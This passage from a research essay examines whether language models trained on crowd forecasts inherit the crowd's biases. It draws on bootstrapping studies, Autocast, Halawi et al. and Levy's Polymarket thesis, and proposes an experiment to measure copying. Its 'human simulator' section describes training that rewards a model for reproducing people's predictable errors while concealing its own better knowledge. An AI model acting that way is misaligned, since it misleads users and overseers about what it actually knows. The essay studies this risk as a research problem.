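If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But a model that improves at mathematics often improves at other tests too, which supports the view that these misses were a single correlated mistake. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters' forecasts still look poor under that assumption, but the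 experts may have been unlucky.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. Raising every forecast about new technology would therefore have made the climate forecasts worse.

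A student trained on a crowd that expects slow AI progress would learn to forecast slow progress, because it can identify which questions are about AI. Correcting the labels is hard because four closely related results are weak evidence of how wrong the next forecasts will be, and forecasters may have adjusted since 2022. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't seem to help either. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the AI then just gives higher estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

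### Correcting labels before training

For some errors, a trainer needs only past outcomes. For others, the trainer needs information that the pooled forecast doesn't contain.

| Error | What a trainer must know to correct the labels |
|---|---|
| Too much change predicted | How often similar changes happen |
| Averages too close to 50% | The best exponent, from resolved questions, and a starting probability |
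| Overpriced longshots | How often contracts at each price win, and how long they tie up money |
| Herding | Individual forecasts made before people saw the crowd's |
| Too little attention to the deadline | How the risk changes over time |
| AI progress underestimated | The size and direction of the crowd's current error |

A trainer can partly correct the crowd's pull towards 50% without knowing the outcomes. Using the median, or averaging log-odds, avoids most of the pull that random error causes in an average of probabilities, but it doesn't correct the part caused by forecasters having different information.

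When many outcomes are known, the trainer doesn't need to know the cause of each error. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* describes a recalibration with two fitted numbers, one that moves all forecasts up or down and one that makes them more or less extreme. Differences in forecasters' information, overpriced longshots and too much predicted change can all make the forecasts for unlikely events too high. Correcting for each separately would probably push those forecasts too low, so a single fit of this kind is safer.

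How much to extremize labels for slow questions also depends on the cause. The same paper finds that forecasters have less separate information to combine when the answer is further away, even within 60 days. If the main cause is forecasters having different information, labels for slow questions may need less extremizing than labels for quick ones, but they may need more if the main cause is that nobody wants to tie up money in correcting a longshot's price.

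The probability that extremizing starts from may matter more than the exponent. Extremizing usually moves forecasts away from 50%, but according to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, it should move them away from the prior, the probability people would have given before they had separate evidence. For example, Metaculus gave a 22% chance of a world war. With the exponent of 2.34 that suited the non-experts' median, extremizing from 50% lowers the label to about 5%. If the prior is 10%, the separate evidence has raised the forecast, so extremizing from the prior raises the label to about 50%. World wars are too rare for a trainer to estimate that prior precisely.

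## Do models trained on human forecasts outperform the humans?

A simple statistical model fitted to one expert's judgments usually predicts a little better than the expert. Much of this gain comes from removing the expert's inconsistency. Pooling has already removed much of that inconsistency from a crowd forecast, so a model trained on crowd forecasts may gain less. None of the language-model studies below shows a model trained on crowd forecasts beating the crowd across a full set of real questions.

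### Models of a single expert

In an older method that psychologists call judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher asks an expert to judge many cases, fits an equation that predicts the judgments from the facts the expert saw, and uses the equation in the expert's place. The researcher doesn't need to know any right answers, because the equation learns only from the expert's judgments, as a student model learns from its supervisor's labels.

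In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched the psychologist's ratings. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and he measured accuracy as the correlation with these diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

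The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 beat the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the models to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists in 79% of comparisons.

Weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves gave a correlation of 0.46. If that is the ceiling, the typical model closed about a sixth of the gap, a PGR of 0.17 (using correlations in place of Brier scores).

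A formula that Goldberg took from earlier work explains when a model wins:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

model's accuracy = G × Re

Re is the accuracy of the best weighted sum, which is 0.46 here. Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's predictions of them, so it is 1 for a judge who applies a weighted sum perfectly consistently. G measures how well the judge's weights match the best ones. C measures any knowledge the judge has that a weighted sum can't express, such as an informative combination of scores. Replacing the judge with the model raises Rs to 1 but loses whatever C contributed.

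Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient and fitted a model to the average. Of his tests, this one is most like training on a crowd forecast.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Rs | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Gain from raising Rs to 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Loss of knowledge the model can't express | 0.05 | 0.05 |

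The model of the pooled ratings did slightly worse than the ratings themselves (PGR −0.18). Pooling had already removed about half of the inconsistency, so modeling had less left to remove, but it still discarded as much knowledge as it did for individual psychologists. Among the 200 patients from one clinic, each of the 29 individual models beat the psychologist it was based on, but the pooled ratings and their model tied at 0.51.

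Goldberg quotes a warning from two other psychologists, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, that a model will also reproduce any misconceptions its judges share. His measure, correlation, would not detect a misconception that shifts every rating by the same amount. A psychologist who rated every patient two points too psychotic would have the same correlation as one who got the level right. Being ten points too high on every forecast worsens a forecaster's Brier score, so a gain in correlation doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

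### What the models had learned from the experts

The usual explanation was that experts apply sound principles inconsistently, and that a model of an expert recovers the principles without the inconsistency. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes describes a test of this explanation that he and Bernard Corrigan published in 1974. They compared models of experts with models whose weights had random sizes but fixed signs, so that a higher college grade, for example, always counted in a student's favor. They generated 10,000 random-weight models for each of five studies, and also tried equal weights.

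| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
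| Values set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights always did better. In these studies, the experts contributed knowledge of which facts mattered and in which direction. The rest of the improvement came from adding up the facts consistently, which the models did by construction.

This weakens the analogy with language models. A weighted sum of 11 scores cannot reproduce most of an expert's errors, but a large language model trained on crowd labels can reproduce much more complicated ones. The calculation of what a student converges to implies that the model will reproduce the crowd's errors wherever it can predict them from its input.

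The method doesn't always work even for single experts. In a study that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, while the models of their judgments classified 72% correctly. Goldberg reanalyzed the data after rescaling some lopsided financial ratios, and 72% of the models then beat their loan officers. Whether a student model beats its supervisor can therefore depend on how its inputs are scaled, even with the same labels.

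Reviews of many studies also find small, uneven gains. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) combined results from 249 judgment tasks. In the working-paper version, which counted 259 tasks, the models outperformed the judges on average in every group of tasks compared. Their advantage was larger where judges were less consistent or less expert. A large crowd's median is steadier than a single judge, which suggests that models trained on crowd forecasts would improve less on the crowd.

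*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists 39 tasks from medicine, business, education and psychology, excluding studies in which the judges received feedback or could learn. The model was more accurate than the judge in 28 tasks, less accurate in 10 and equally accurate in one. The median gain in correlation was 0.04, but results on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.73. These gains are probably a little too high, because the formula above was applied to the same cases used to fit the models. In Goldberg's data, the average gain fell from 0.03 to 0.02 when he fitted the models to a quarter of the patients and tested them on the rest.

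### Autocast and the half-crowd target

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to use crowd forecasts in training language models. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, they introduced Autocast, a dataset of dated news articles and 6,707 forecasting questions from Metaculus and two other platforms. Nearly 3,000 of the questions had not resolved, and some concerned events decades away. The team proposed training on the unresolved questions too, using the crowd forecast as a proxy for the truth.

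Their main experiment used crowd forecasts differently. One model read the ten most relevant news articles for each question and learned from the outcome. A second read one article a day and gave a new forecast each day. Each day's target was the average of that day's crowd forecast and the eventual outcome, so if the crowd gave 70% to an event that later happened, the target was 85%. This target requires an outcome, so it can't be used for the unresolved questions.

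Training on the crowd's forecasts made little difference to accuracy. On a combined score for yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions, models trained on the crowd's daily forecasts averaged 37.8 across three sizes and models trained on outcomes averaged 37.2, while the human crowd scored 82.5. The largest outcome-trained model had the highest score of any model, 40.6.

Calibration improved much more. The calibration error was 40% for the largest outcome-trained model, 17% for the model with crowd forecasts in its training target and 8% for the crowd itself. A model that repeatedly sees the same 0s and 1s can learn to give forecasts just as extreme, and mixing in the crowd forecast makes most targets less extreme. But the two models also differed in design, in the news they read and in how many forecasts they made for each question, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement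 came from the labels.

### Training on answers that beat the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searches for news, writes out its reasoning and averages several forecasts. They used both outcomes and crowd forecasts to choose what to train on:

1. Two language models wrote 73,632 pieces of reasoning about resolved questions, each ending in a forecast.
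2. The team kept a forecast only if it had a lower Brier score than the crowd's.
3. To prevent overconfidence, they dropped any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's.
4. They averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's and used the result as the target, together with the reasoning.

This left 13,253 examples, and GPT-4 was trained on the 6,000 most recent. With an equal average in the last step, no target can be more than 7.5 points from the crowd forecast, so each target is the crowd forecast moved slightly towards what happened.

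The war question from earlier shows how this filter would affect a crowd error. Suppose the crowd forecasts 22% and the candidate forecasts are spread evenly around that. If the event doesn't happen, the team keeps forecasts between 7% and 22%, and the average target is about 18%. If it does happen, the average target is about 26%. When the best attainable probability is 12%, the targets average 19.2% over many such questions, so most of the crowd's error remains. When the crowd's 22% is exactly right, they average 19.9%. Most of the shift from 22% therefore comes from the filter, which favors forecasts that moved toward the eventual outcome and so makes even a correct crowd forecast more extreme.

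Training improved the system's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179. The crowd scored 0.149 on the same questions, so training closed about a fifth of the gap. Because the crowd was the stronger forecaster, the experiment doesn't test weak supervision.

The trained system scored slightly better than the crowd on some subsets of the forecasts. Halawi and colleagues used a separate set of questions to find conditions under which the system did well: a crowd forecast between 30% and 70%, an early date and at least five relevant articles. On test forecasts that met the first condition, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. On the 22% that met all three, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. All four scores are close to the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and their standard errors are between 0.003 and 0.005, so this is weak evidence that the system beat the crowd even on these subsets. Averaging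 the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd, improved the crowd's score on all questions from 0.149 to 0.146. The system may therefore have had some information that the crowd lacked, even though it learned from targets so close to the crowd's forecasts.

### Training on market prices alone

Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), comes closer to pure crowd supervision. Levy trained small open models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the 512 most-traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. The target for each question was its current price. Another AI system searched the web and wrote a short summary of relevant news for each question.

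The training method, GRPO, works by comparison. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning, and a formula gives each answer a reward. Training then makes the reasoning behind above-average answers more likely and the reasoning behind below-average answers less likely. With q for the market price and f for the forecast, the reward was:

reward = q × log(f) + (1 − q) × log(1 − f)

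This is highest when f equals q. Levy limited the penalty for any one question to −5, because the penalty for a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% could otherwise be infinite.

#### The arithmetic experiment

Levy chose prices over outcomes partly because of an experiment with school arithmetic problems. He selected problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways:

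1. The reward depended on how close the model came to the true answer.
2. Levy treated the answer as a probability and drew a random outcome from it. If the answer was 60, the target was 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise.
3. The reward depended only on whether the model used the right format.

The first version imitates training on the best attainable probability, and the second imitates training on outcomes. The third tests training on labels that contain no information about the answer. After 512 problems, the model trained on true answers solved about 75% correctly and the format-only model about 67.5%. Across several random draws, the model trained on random outcomes averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

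Levy concludes that random outcomes usually do more harm than good. The model trained on them trailed the one trained on true answers by four standard deviations, so the true answers were clearly better labels. The evidence of harm is much weaker, because the model trailed the format-only model by only one standard deviation. The test also counts an answer of 59 as wrong when the right one is 60, although the same error in a forecast would add just 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. And because the true answers represent a crowd with no bias or noise, the experiment can't show whether an imperfect market price is a better label than an outcome.

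There was also a flaw in the training method that affected only the random outcomes. GRPO divides each answer's lead over the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model gives two answers, 80% and 90%, with the squared error as the penalty:

- If the event happens, 90% does better by 0.03.
- If it doesn't, 80% does better by 0.17.
- On average, 80% wins, because 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.034 is more than 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024.

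GRPO divides rewards by their spread, so a win by 0.03 counts as much as a win by 0.17. The 90% answer wins four times out of five, so training favors it even though it is overconfident. This problem doesn't arise when the reward is based on a known price, because the same answer earns the highest reward every time. In a note added to the second version of his thesis, Levy cites a paper by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec that found better calibration without dividing by the spread. He regrets keeping the division and says it weakens his outcome-based results.

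#### The headline result and how Levy scored it

The table shows the average reward, where closer to zero is better. Levy trained each size of model twice and compared the trained models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that he did not train.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.975 | −0.305 |
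| Qwen, 7 billion | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

The thesis describes this as better forecasting than Claude's. But the score measures distance from the market price, not from the actual outcome, so a model could get these numbers by learning to predict either events or how Polymarket traders price them.

As in the war example, a forecaster who knew better than the crowd would score worse on this measure. If the price is 22% and the best attainable probability is 12%, a forecast of 12% scores worse than one of 22% against the price (−0.566 versus −0.527) but better on average against outcomes (−0.367 versus −0.400). Unlike Claude, the small models had also just been trained to match Polymarket prices.

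Some of the improvement may come from learning the average price, which is simpler than either skill. With natural logarithms, always answering 50% scores −0.693 whatever the prices are. All three small models started out below that score, and Claude was only slightly above it. Always answering with the average price would score higher. If that average were 15%, the score would be −0.42, about the same as the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Levy's table doesn't include this baseline, so it isn't clear how well the models had learned to tell one question from another.

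Model size made no difference after training, which Levy takes as a sign that the short summaries limited every model. In one case, a summary wrongly concluded that strikes had broken the ceasefire between Israel and Iran by a certain date, and the trained model answered 100% when the market was at 0.6%. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models, so the small models' lead may depend on how little information the models had.

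Levy also reports that some summaries leaked the market price. Of 1,024 summaries, one contained the exact price and seven contained figures close to it. Four of these eight were among the short summaries behind the table. Levy calculates that they could change the gap between two models by at most 5 × 4/512, or 0.039, far less than the actual gaps of 0.2 to 0.3. However, he says he used only the last 128 questions for validation. If all four leaks fell among those, the limit would be 5 × 4/128, or 0.156. That is still smaller than the gaps, so leaked prices alone don't explain the result.

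According to the same note, Levy did not separate training and validation questions by date, though in his experience this makes no difference. Scoring the saved forecasts against outcomes once the markets resolve would better test the main claim. But with 128 questions, it could detect only a large difference in skill.

### Training on outcomes instead

Levy first trained models on the outcomes of real events, using resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, so they saw nothing written after the forecast date. They ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames the noise in outcomes. But the models trained on prices had different questions and a different source of information, so the labels may not be the main reason. The flaw in GRPO isn't an obvious explanation either, since it pushes forecasts away from 50%.

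He also points to an earlier attempt by Turtel and colleagues to train small models on outcomes. In his reading, those models failed to beat larger ones without that training. But the group's more recent models, which learned from 7,076 outcomes, did much better than always forecasting 50%, so thousands of outcomes can teach a language model to forecast.

None of these studies trained identical models on the same questions, one with crowd labels and one with outcome labels, and then scored both on later outcomes. The older studies made roughly this comparison for weighted sums. In the four that report figures for both, weights fitted to outcomes beat weights fitted to the judges' predictions. For the psychiatric patients, the scores were 0.46 and 0.31.

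But in three of those four studies, equal weights, which ignore outcomes, did better than weights fitted to outcomes. Dawes explains that fitted weights are unstable in small samples and may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal ones. The studies of grades had 90 students and ten predictors, or nine cases per predictor. In the study of 861 patients, which had 78 cases per predictor, the fitted weights easily beat equal ones.

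### How many outcomes it takes to beat a biased crowd

The same trade-off between noise and bias applies to forecasts, as the SpaceX example showed. In the earlier worked example, the best attainable probability p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the crowd forecasts 0.8p + 0.1, plus or minus 0.1 at random. Suppose a student sees N similar questions with the same p and learns the average of their labels.

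With outcome labels, the expected squared error of that average is p(1 − p)/N, which comes to 0.167/N when averaged over all values of p. With crowd labels, the noise contributes only 0.01/N, but the pull towards 50% adds 0.0033 that never shrinks. The two errors are equal when:

0.1667/N = 0.0033 + 0.01/N

This gives N = 47, above which outcomes become a better training signal than crowd forecasts. For a single question, the crowd forecast has an error of 0.013, compared with 0.167 for the outcome.

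The number of similar questions needed before outcomes become better training labels than the crowd's forecasts depends heavily on the crowd's bias. If the pull towards 50% were half as strong, it would be about 188. The number also varies with the true probability, p. At p = 0.5 this crowd has no bias, so its forecasts remain the better labels however many questions there are. At p = 0.6 it takes more than 575 questions for outcomes to become better, but at p = 0.9 they are better from the 13th question.

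Levy's 512 questions would include 47 of each kind only if there were at most ten kinds, which seems unlikely because the questions cover everything people bet on. Market prices were therefore a reasonable choice of label for such a small set, even if they were somewhat biased. At 47 per kind, 7,076 outcomes would be enough for about 150 kinds. But a language model doesn't sort questions into separate kinds, and what it learns from one election affects its forecasts about others. A trainer would have to find the real crossover by training on increasing numbers of outcomes and testing each version on resolved questions it had not seen.

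The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. A pandemic or a financial crisis can decide hundreds of questions at once, and a student trained on that period will learn from one surprise as if it were many. If the outcomes of similar questions had a correlation of 0.02, their average would have an error of at least 0.0033, however many questions there were. That is as large as the crowd's bias in this example, so outcomes would never give a better estimate than the crowd. Crowd labels don't have this problem because they record what people expected before the surprise.

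### Mixing crowd and outcome labels

A trainer who has both labels for a question doesn't have to choose between them. The target can be a weighted average:

target = w × crowd forecast + (1 − w) × outcome

In the worked example the two errors are unrelated, so mixing the labels reduces both the noise from outcomes and the bias from the crowd. The table gives the student's expected squared error with each kind of label. The last two columns show the best weight on the crowd and the resulting error.

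| Similar questions | Outcomes only | Crowd only | Equal mix | Best weight on crowd | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0167 | 0.0043 | 0.0053 | 79% | 0.0034 |
| 47 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0018 | 50% | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0034 | 0.0013 | 33% | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.0009 | 5% | 0.0002 |

The best mix is always at least slightly better than either label alone, but the best weight depends heavily on the number of similar questions. Autocast's equal mix would beat both labels with between 14 and 146 similar questions. With fewer, the crowd alone would be better, and with more, outcomes alone would be. A fixed weight therefore gives the crowd too much influence once outcomes are plentiful, and the student keeps some of the crowd's bias that more weight on outcomes could have removed.

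Training the student on crowd labels first and outcomes second may be more efficient. The crowd labels have little noise and teach the student to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but in the example they leave it answering 0.8p + 0.1. The trainer can correct this error by fitting a straight line from the student's answers to the outcomes, much like the two-number recalibration described for crowd forecasts. All the resolved questions help to fit the line because the same line applies to every question. By the usual formula for the error of a fitted line, about 80 resolved questions in total would make the corrected student better than the uncorrected one, whereas training on outcome labels alone takes more than 47 questions of each kind.

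This works so well only because the example's crowd makes the same kind of error on every subject. If a crowd gave too much probability to wars and too little to advances in AI, a single line fitted to all the questions would average the two errors and correct neither. The trainer would then need a separate correction for each subject, and enough resolved questions on that subject to fit it.

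## Is a crowd's opinion easier to imitate than a weak model's labels?

A crowd's opinion is probably easier to imitate than a weak model's labels, although the evidence is indirect. Language models are trained on text that is full of people's expectations and contains almost nothing about the mistakes of small language models. A student model may therefore already represent what people would forecast, and a few crowd labels might be enough to make it give those forecasts. However, models do much worse when they aren't given the market price, so they either can't infer the crowd's forecast precisely or don't use it.

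### How people differ from small models as supervisors

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments may have been too easy, one of which they call "imitation saliency". A concept is salient to a model if the model already represents it so clearly that a little training brings it out. Nothing in particular would have led their student models to represent a smaller model's answers, but Burns and colleagues expect future models to be "very good at predicting what humans will think and say". They conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will learn less about the task from those labels.

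Knowing who the favorite is helps a model predict the next word of an article written the day before an election, whether or not the favorite wins. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, therefore rewards a model for representing what people expect. Examples of these expectations appear in polls, betting odds, economists' forecasts and comments on forecasting sites.

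The other difference is that the models had already seen text resembling the benchmark questions, which Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage". On many of these tasks, prompting the largest models with five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, and the researchers suspect that leakage helped prompting most.

Leaked correct answers to a science benchmark help the student outperform its supervisor. On open forecasting questions, leakage instead helps the student match its supervisor, the crowd, because text written before an event contains people's forecasts but not the outcome.

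Prompting may make this worse. Burns and colleagues argue that a prompt with examples encourages a model to continue human writing, whereas fine-tuning encourages it to use what it has learned, regardless of how it learned it. A prompt that lists several Metaculus questions with their crowd forecasts looks like a page from Metaculus, so the natural continuation is another crowd forecast.

### The human-simulator argument

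The worry about imitation comes from the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which asks how to get a very capable model to reveal what it knows. A "human simulator" is a model that answers as a person would, instead of giving its own best prediction. Applied to forecasting, the argument goes as follows:

1. The model knows things about future events that the crowd doesn't.
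2. The trainer rewards it for matching the crowd's forecasts.
3. Where the crowd is right, a model that predicts the event and a model that simulates the crowd earn the same reward.
4. Where the crowd makes a predictable error, the simulator earns more, so training favors it.

The argument assumes that the model can predict the crowd's errors from its input, and that nothing else in training, such as the model's starting point or early stopping, outweighs the advantage in the last step. The report looks for methods that work even in the worst case, so it only has to show that a human simulator could result. It doesn't show how often one would. A student could also move only part of the way from its own forecast to the crowd's.

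### How many labels imitation might take

A ready-made concept of what people expect could greatly reduce the number of labels needed to teach a crowd's errors. Suppose a student already has two numbers for each question, its own estimate and its estimate of what people would say. Training only has to find the weight w in:

answer = own estimate + w × (what people would say − own estimate)

If w is 0, the student predicts the event, and if w is 1, it imitates the crowd. Suppose the student's forecast of the event and its prediction of the crowd's forecast differ by 0.1 on every question, and the labels vary randomly around the latter with a standard deviation of 0.1. After n labels, the standard error of w is 1/√n. With 16 labels it is 0.25, so 0 and 1 are four standard errors apart and the student could distinguish them.

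Now suppose the student has no concept of what people would say and has to learn the error separately for each kind of question. It needs 16 labels per kind to measure the error equally well, or 8,000 labels for 500 kinds. The 512 Polymarket questions in Levy's thesis would be plenty for the first student but far too few for this one. A real model would need fewer than 8,000, because it applies what it learns about one kind of question to others.

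Copying a more accurate crowd takes more labels, though it also does less harm. If the crowd is usually off by only 0.03, even the student with the ready-made concept needs about 180 labels.

### Crowd forecasts in training data and search results

A model doesn't have to infer the crowd's forecast if the forecast was in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model could have learned their views long before the question resolved. Two models whose training data ended at about the same time may also have seen different amounts of this material, which makes them harder to compare. The paper argues that models could copy such forecasts, but it doesn't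 measure how often they do.

A model is most likely to have read discussion of a forecasting question if the question stays open for years. Metaculus' question about the world's population in 2100 dates from 2018, so a model trained in 2026 could have read eight years of discussion about it.

Researchers who test a model on past questions usually try to hide everything published after the forecast date. This removes outcomes but leaves crowd forecasts published before that date. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) restricted searches by date, had a second model check the results and blocked sites that might show the answer. In an audit of one set of questions, another model judged that only 1.5% of the search results the system saw contained later information. But the audit did not look for earlier crowd forecasts, and a newspaper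 article that quoted the betting odds could have passed every check.

A trainer could avoid memorized forecasts by using only questions that opened after the model's release. The official end date of the model's training data is a less reliable threshold. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November when the prompt stated a later cutoff. The paper notes that the model may have guessed, since newspapers in October had already discussed a visit.

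### Can models predict what people will say?

Reward models learn to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. This shows that models can learn human judgments from many examples, but not that they could predict those judgments before training. The forecasts of Levy's small models also moved much closer to Polymarket prices after training, though some of that improvement may come from learning the average price.

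Another approach is to show a model the crowd forecast and see how much it helps. If the model had already worked out the forecast and was using it, seeing it would make no difference. Murphy tested a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which searches the web in steps and keeps a running summary of the evidence with a current probability. The test used 400 questions from ForecastBench, half of them market questions, the only ones with a crowd forecast to show. Murphy scored each forecast with a simpler version of the Brier Index than ForecastBench's own:

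index = 100 × (1 − |forecast − outcome|)

Showing the crowd forecast improved the average score by 1.7 points, meaning forecasts were 1.7 percentage points closer to the outcomes. Web search improved it twice as much, by 3.4 points. The gain from the crowd forecast on market questions alone must have been larger than 1.7 points, since the other half of the questions had no crowd forecast. The table gives scores for market questions. Its figure for always answering 0% is derived from the share of these questions that resolved as yes, about 12%, rather than taken from Murphy.

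| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Gemini alone, without search, tools or crowd forecast | 80.9 |
| Full system without crowd forecast | 87.0 |
| Always answering 0% | about 88 |
| Crowd forecast, unchanged | 90.6 |
| Full system with crowd forecast, then recalibrated | 94.8 |

This index rewards overconfidence. Always answering 0% would have scored better than the full system did without the crowd forecast, so part of the 1.7 points may come from low prices pulling forecasts towards 0. A later version of the paper uses ForecastBench's index, which rewards overconfidence less. On that index, the recalibrated system beat the unchanged crowd forecast by 2.3 points on market questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

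Even if the gain is real, it is hard to interpret. A small gain might mean that the system's searches had already found the facts behind the crowd's forecast, or that they had found the forecast itself. Murphy also describes a tool that looks up past prices on Polymarket and Manifold, although the system did about as well on market questions without any such tools (87.8). Because Murphy asked the system only about events, the test doesn't measure how well it would have predicted the crowd's forecasts.

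### Why a crowd may be hard to copy

Limited fine-tuning data may keep a student from learning its supervisor's errors, which might explain why larger students copied fewer of them. Burns and colleagues built a student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly, but the two still disagreed on some questions, probably because the student had limited data and a light penalty on complexity. But the earlier calculation suggests that limited data protects a student much less if it already represents the crowd's opinion.

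They found that stronger penalties on complexity and limits on how much training could change the model did not help their students. This result may not carry over to crowds either because, as they point out, such measures could matter more when the student fits its labels well, as it might with human labels.

A crowd's exact forecast is also hard to infer, because it depends on who took part and when they last updated. A student can't tell from the war question alone whether to expect June's 25% or September's 22%. For an obscure question, there may be no published expectations to learn from. This fits ForecastBench's paired runs, in which models did far worse without the market price. But a student doesn't need the exact number to learn a broad error from the crowd, such as overestimating the probability of vivid dangers.

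Pretraining also teaches models how past events turned out, which gives them a basis for disagreeing with the crowd. One of Murphy's questions, which resolved to no, asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, the system lowered its initial forecast from 50% to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the forecast to 65% after finding Donald Trump's order to rename the gulf, then settled on 28% because the site's maps were fixed images that could take years to update.

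These reasons are about the event, not about what people expected. However, the five runs averaged 57%, so information about past renamings didn't keep the system's forecast low. The written reasons may also not have produced the forecast.

Knowledge of the past can also help a model imitate the crowd. A model trained on text about the favorite-longshot bias could use that knowledge to correct a market price or to predict it, and training on crowd labels rewards the second use. A trainer might counter this by choosing what text the student is trained on before fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues note that further training on online reviews makes a model represent sentiment more clearly. Similarly, training on reports of how past events turned out might help a student represent base rates more clearly, whereas training on forecasters' comments might help it represent what forecasters say.

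### An experiment to compare the two

Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results with human supervisors who know much less than the student model, such as third-grade children. Researchers could compare children's labels on exam questions with equally accurate labels from a small model, and could identify the wrong labels in both sets. This would show whether human errors are generally easier to copy than a small model's, but not whether the same is true for forecasts.

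A forecasting version could use several thousand resolved questions that opened after the student's release, with search turned off:

1. Estimate the best attainable probability for each question with a separate system fitted to outcomes. This is the reference.
2. Subtract the reference from the crowd's forecast and from a small model's forecast to find each supervisor's errors. Rescale the small model's errors to the same average size as the crowd's.
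3. Make three sets of labels by adding to the reference the crowd's errors, the small model's errors, or the crowd's errors shuffled among the questions.
4. Fine-tune copies of the same student on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 labels from each set.
5. On new questions, measure how much of each supervisor's error the student repeats:

share copied = average of [(student − reference) × supervisor's error] / average of (supervisor's error)²

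The share is 1 for a student that copies every error in full and about 0 for one whose errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. Students trained on shuffled errors are a baseline because they could not have learned either supervisor's pattern. Any share they have comes from errors the model already made or from mistakes in the reference, so researchers should subtract it from the other results.

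If the student copied half of the crowd's errors after 300 labels but needed 3,000 to copy half of the small model's, the crowd's errors would be easier to learn. They might be easier only because they are simpler, as a general pull towards 50% would be. To check, researchers could train a basic model that only counts the words in each question and has no information about people. If it also learned the crowd's errors faster, their simplicity would be enough to explain the difference.

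## Which tests of a model's answers reveal copying when outcomes are unknown?

Without known outcomes, a model's answers can't prove that it copied the crowd, but some patterns are strong evidence that it did. The strongest is a mistake that the model shares with the crowd and that no good forecaster would make. Every test depends on an assumption about the crowd or the model and can mislead when that assumption is false. Researchers have run consistency checks on ordinary language models and have tried out, with people, scoring rules that don't need outcomes. Nobody appears to have used any of these tests on a model trained on crowd forecasts.

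### What two forecasts leave open

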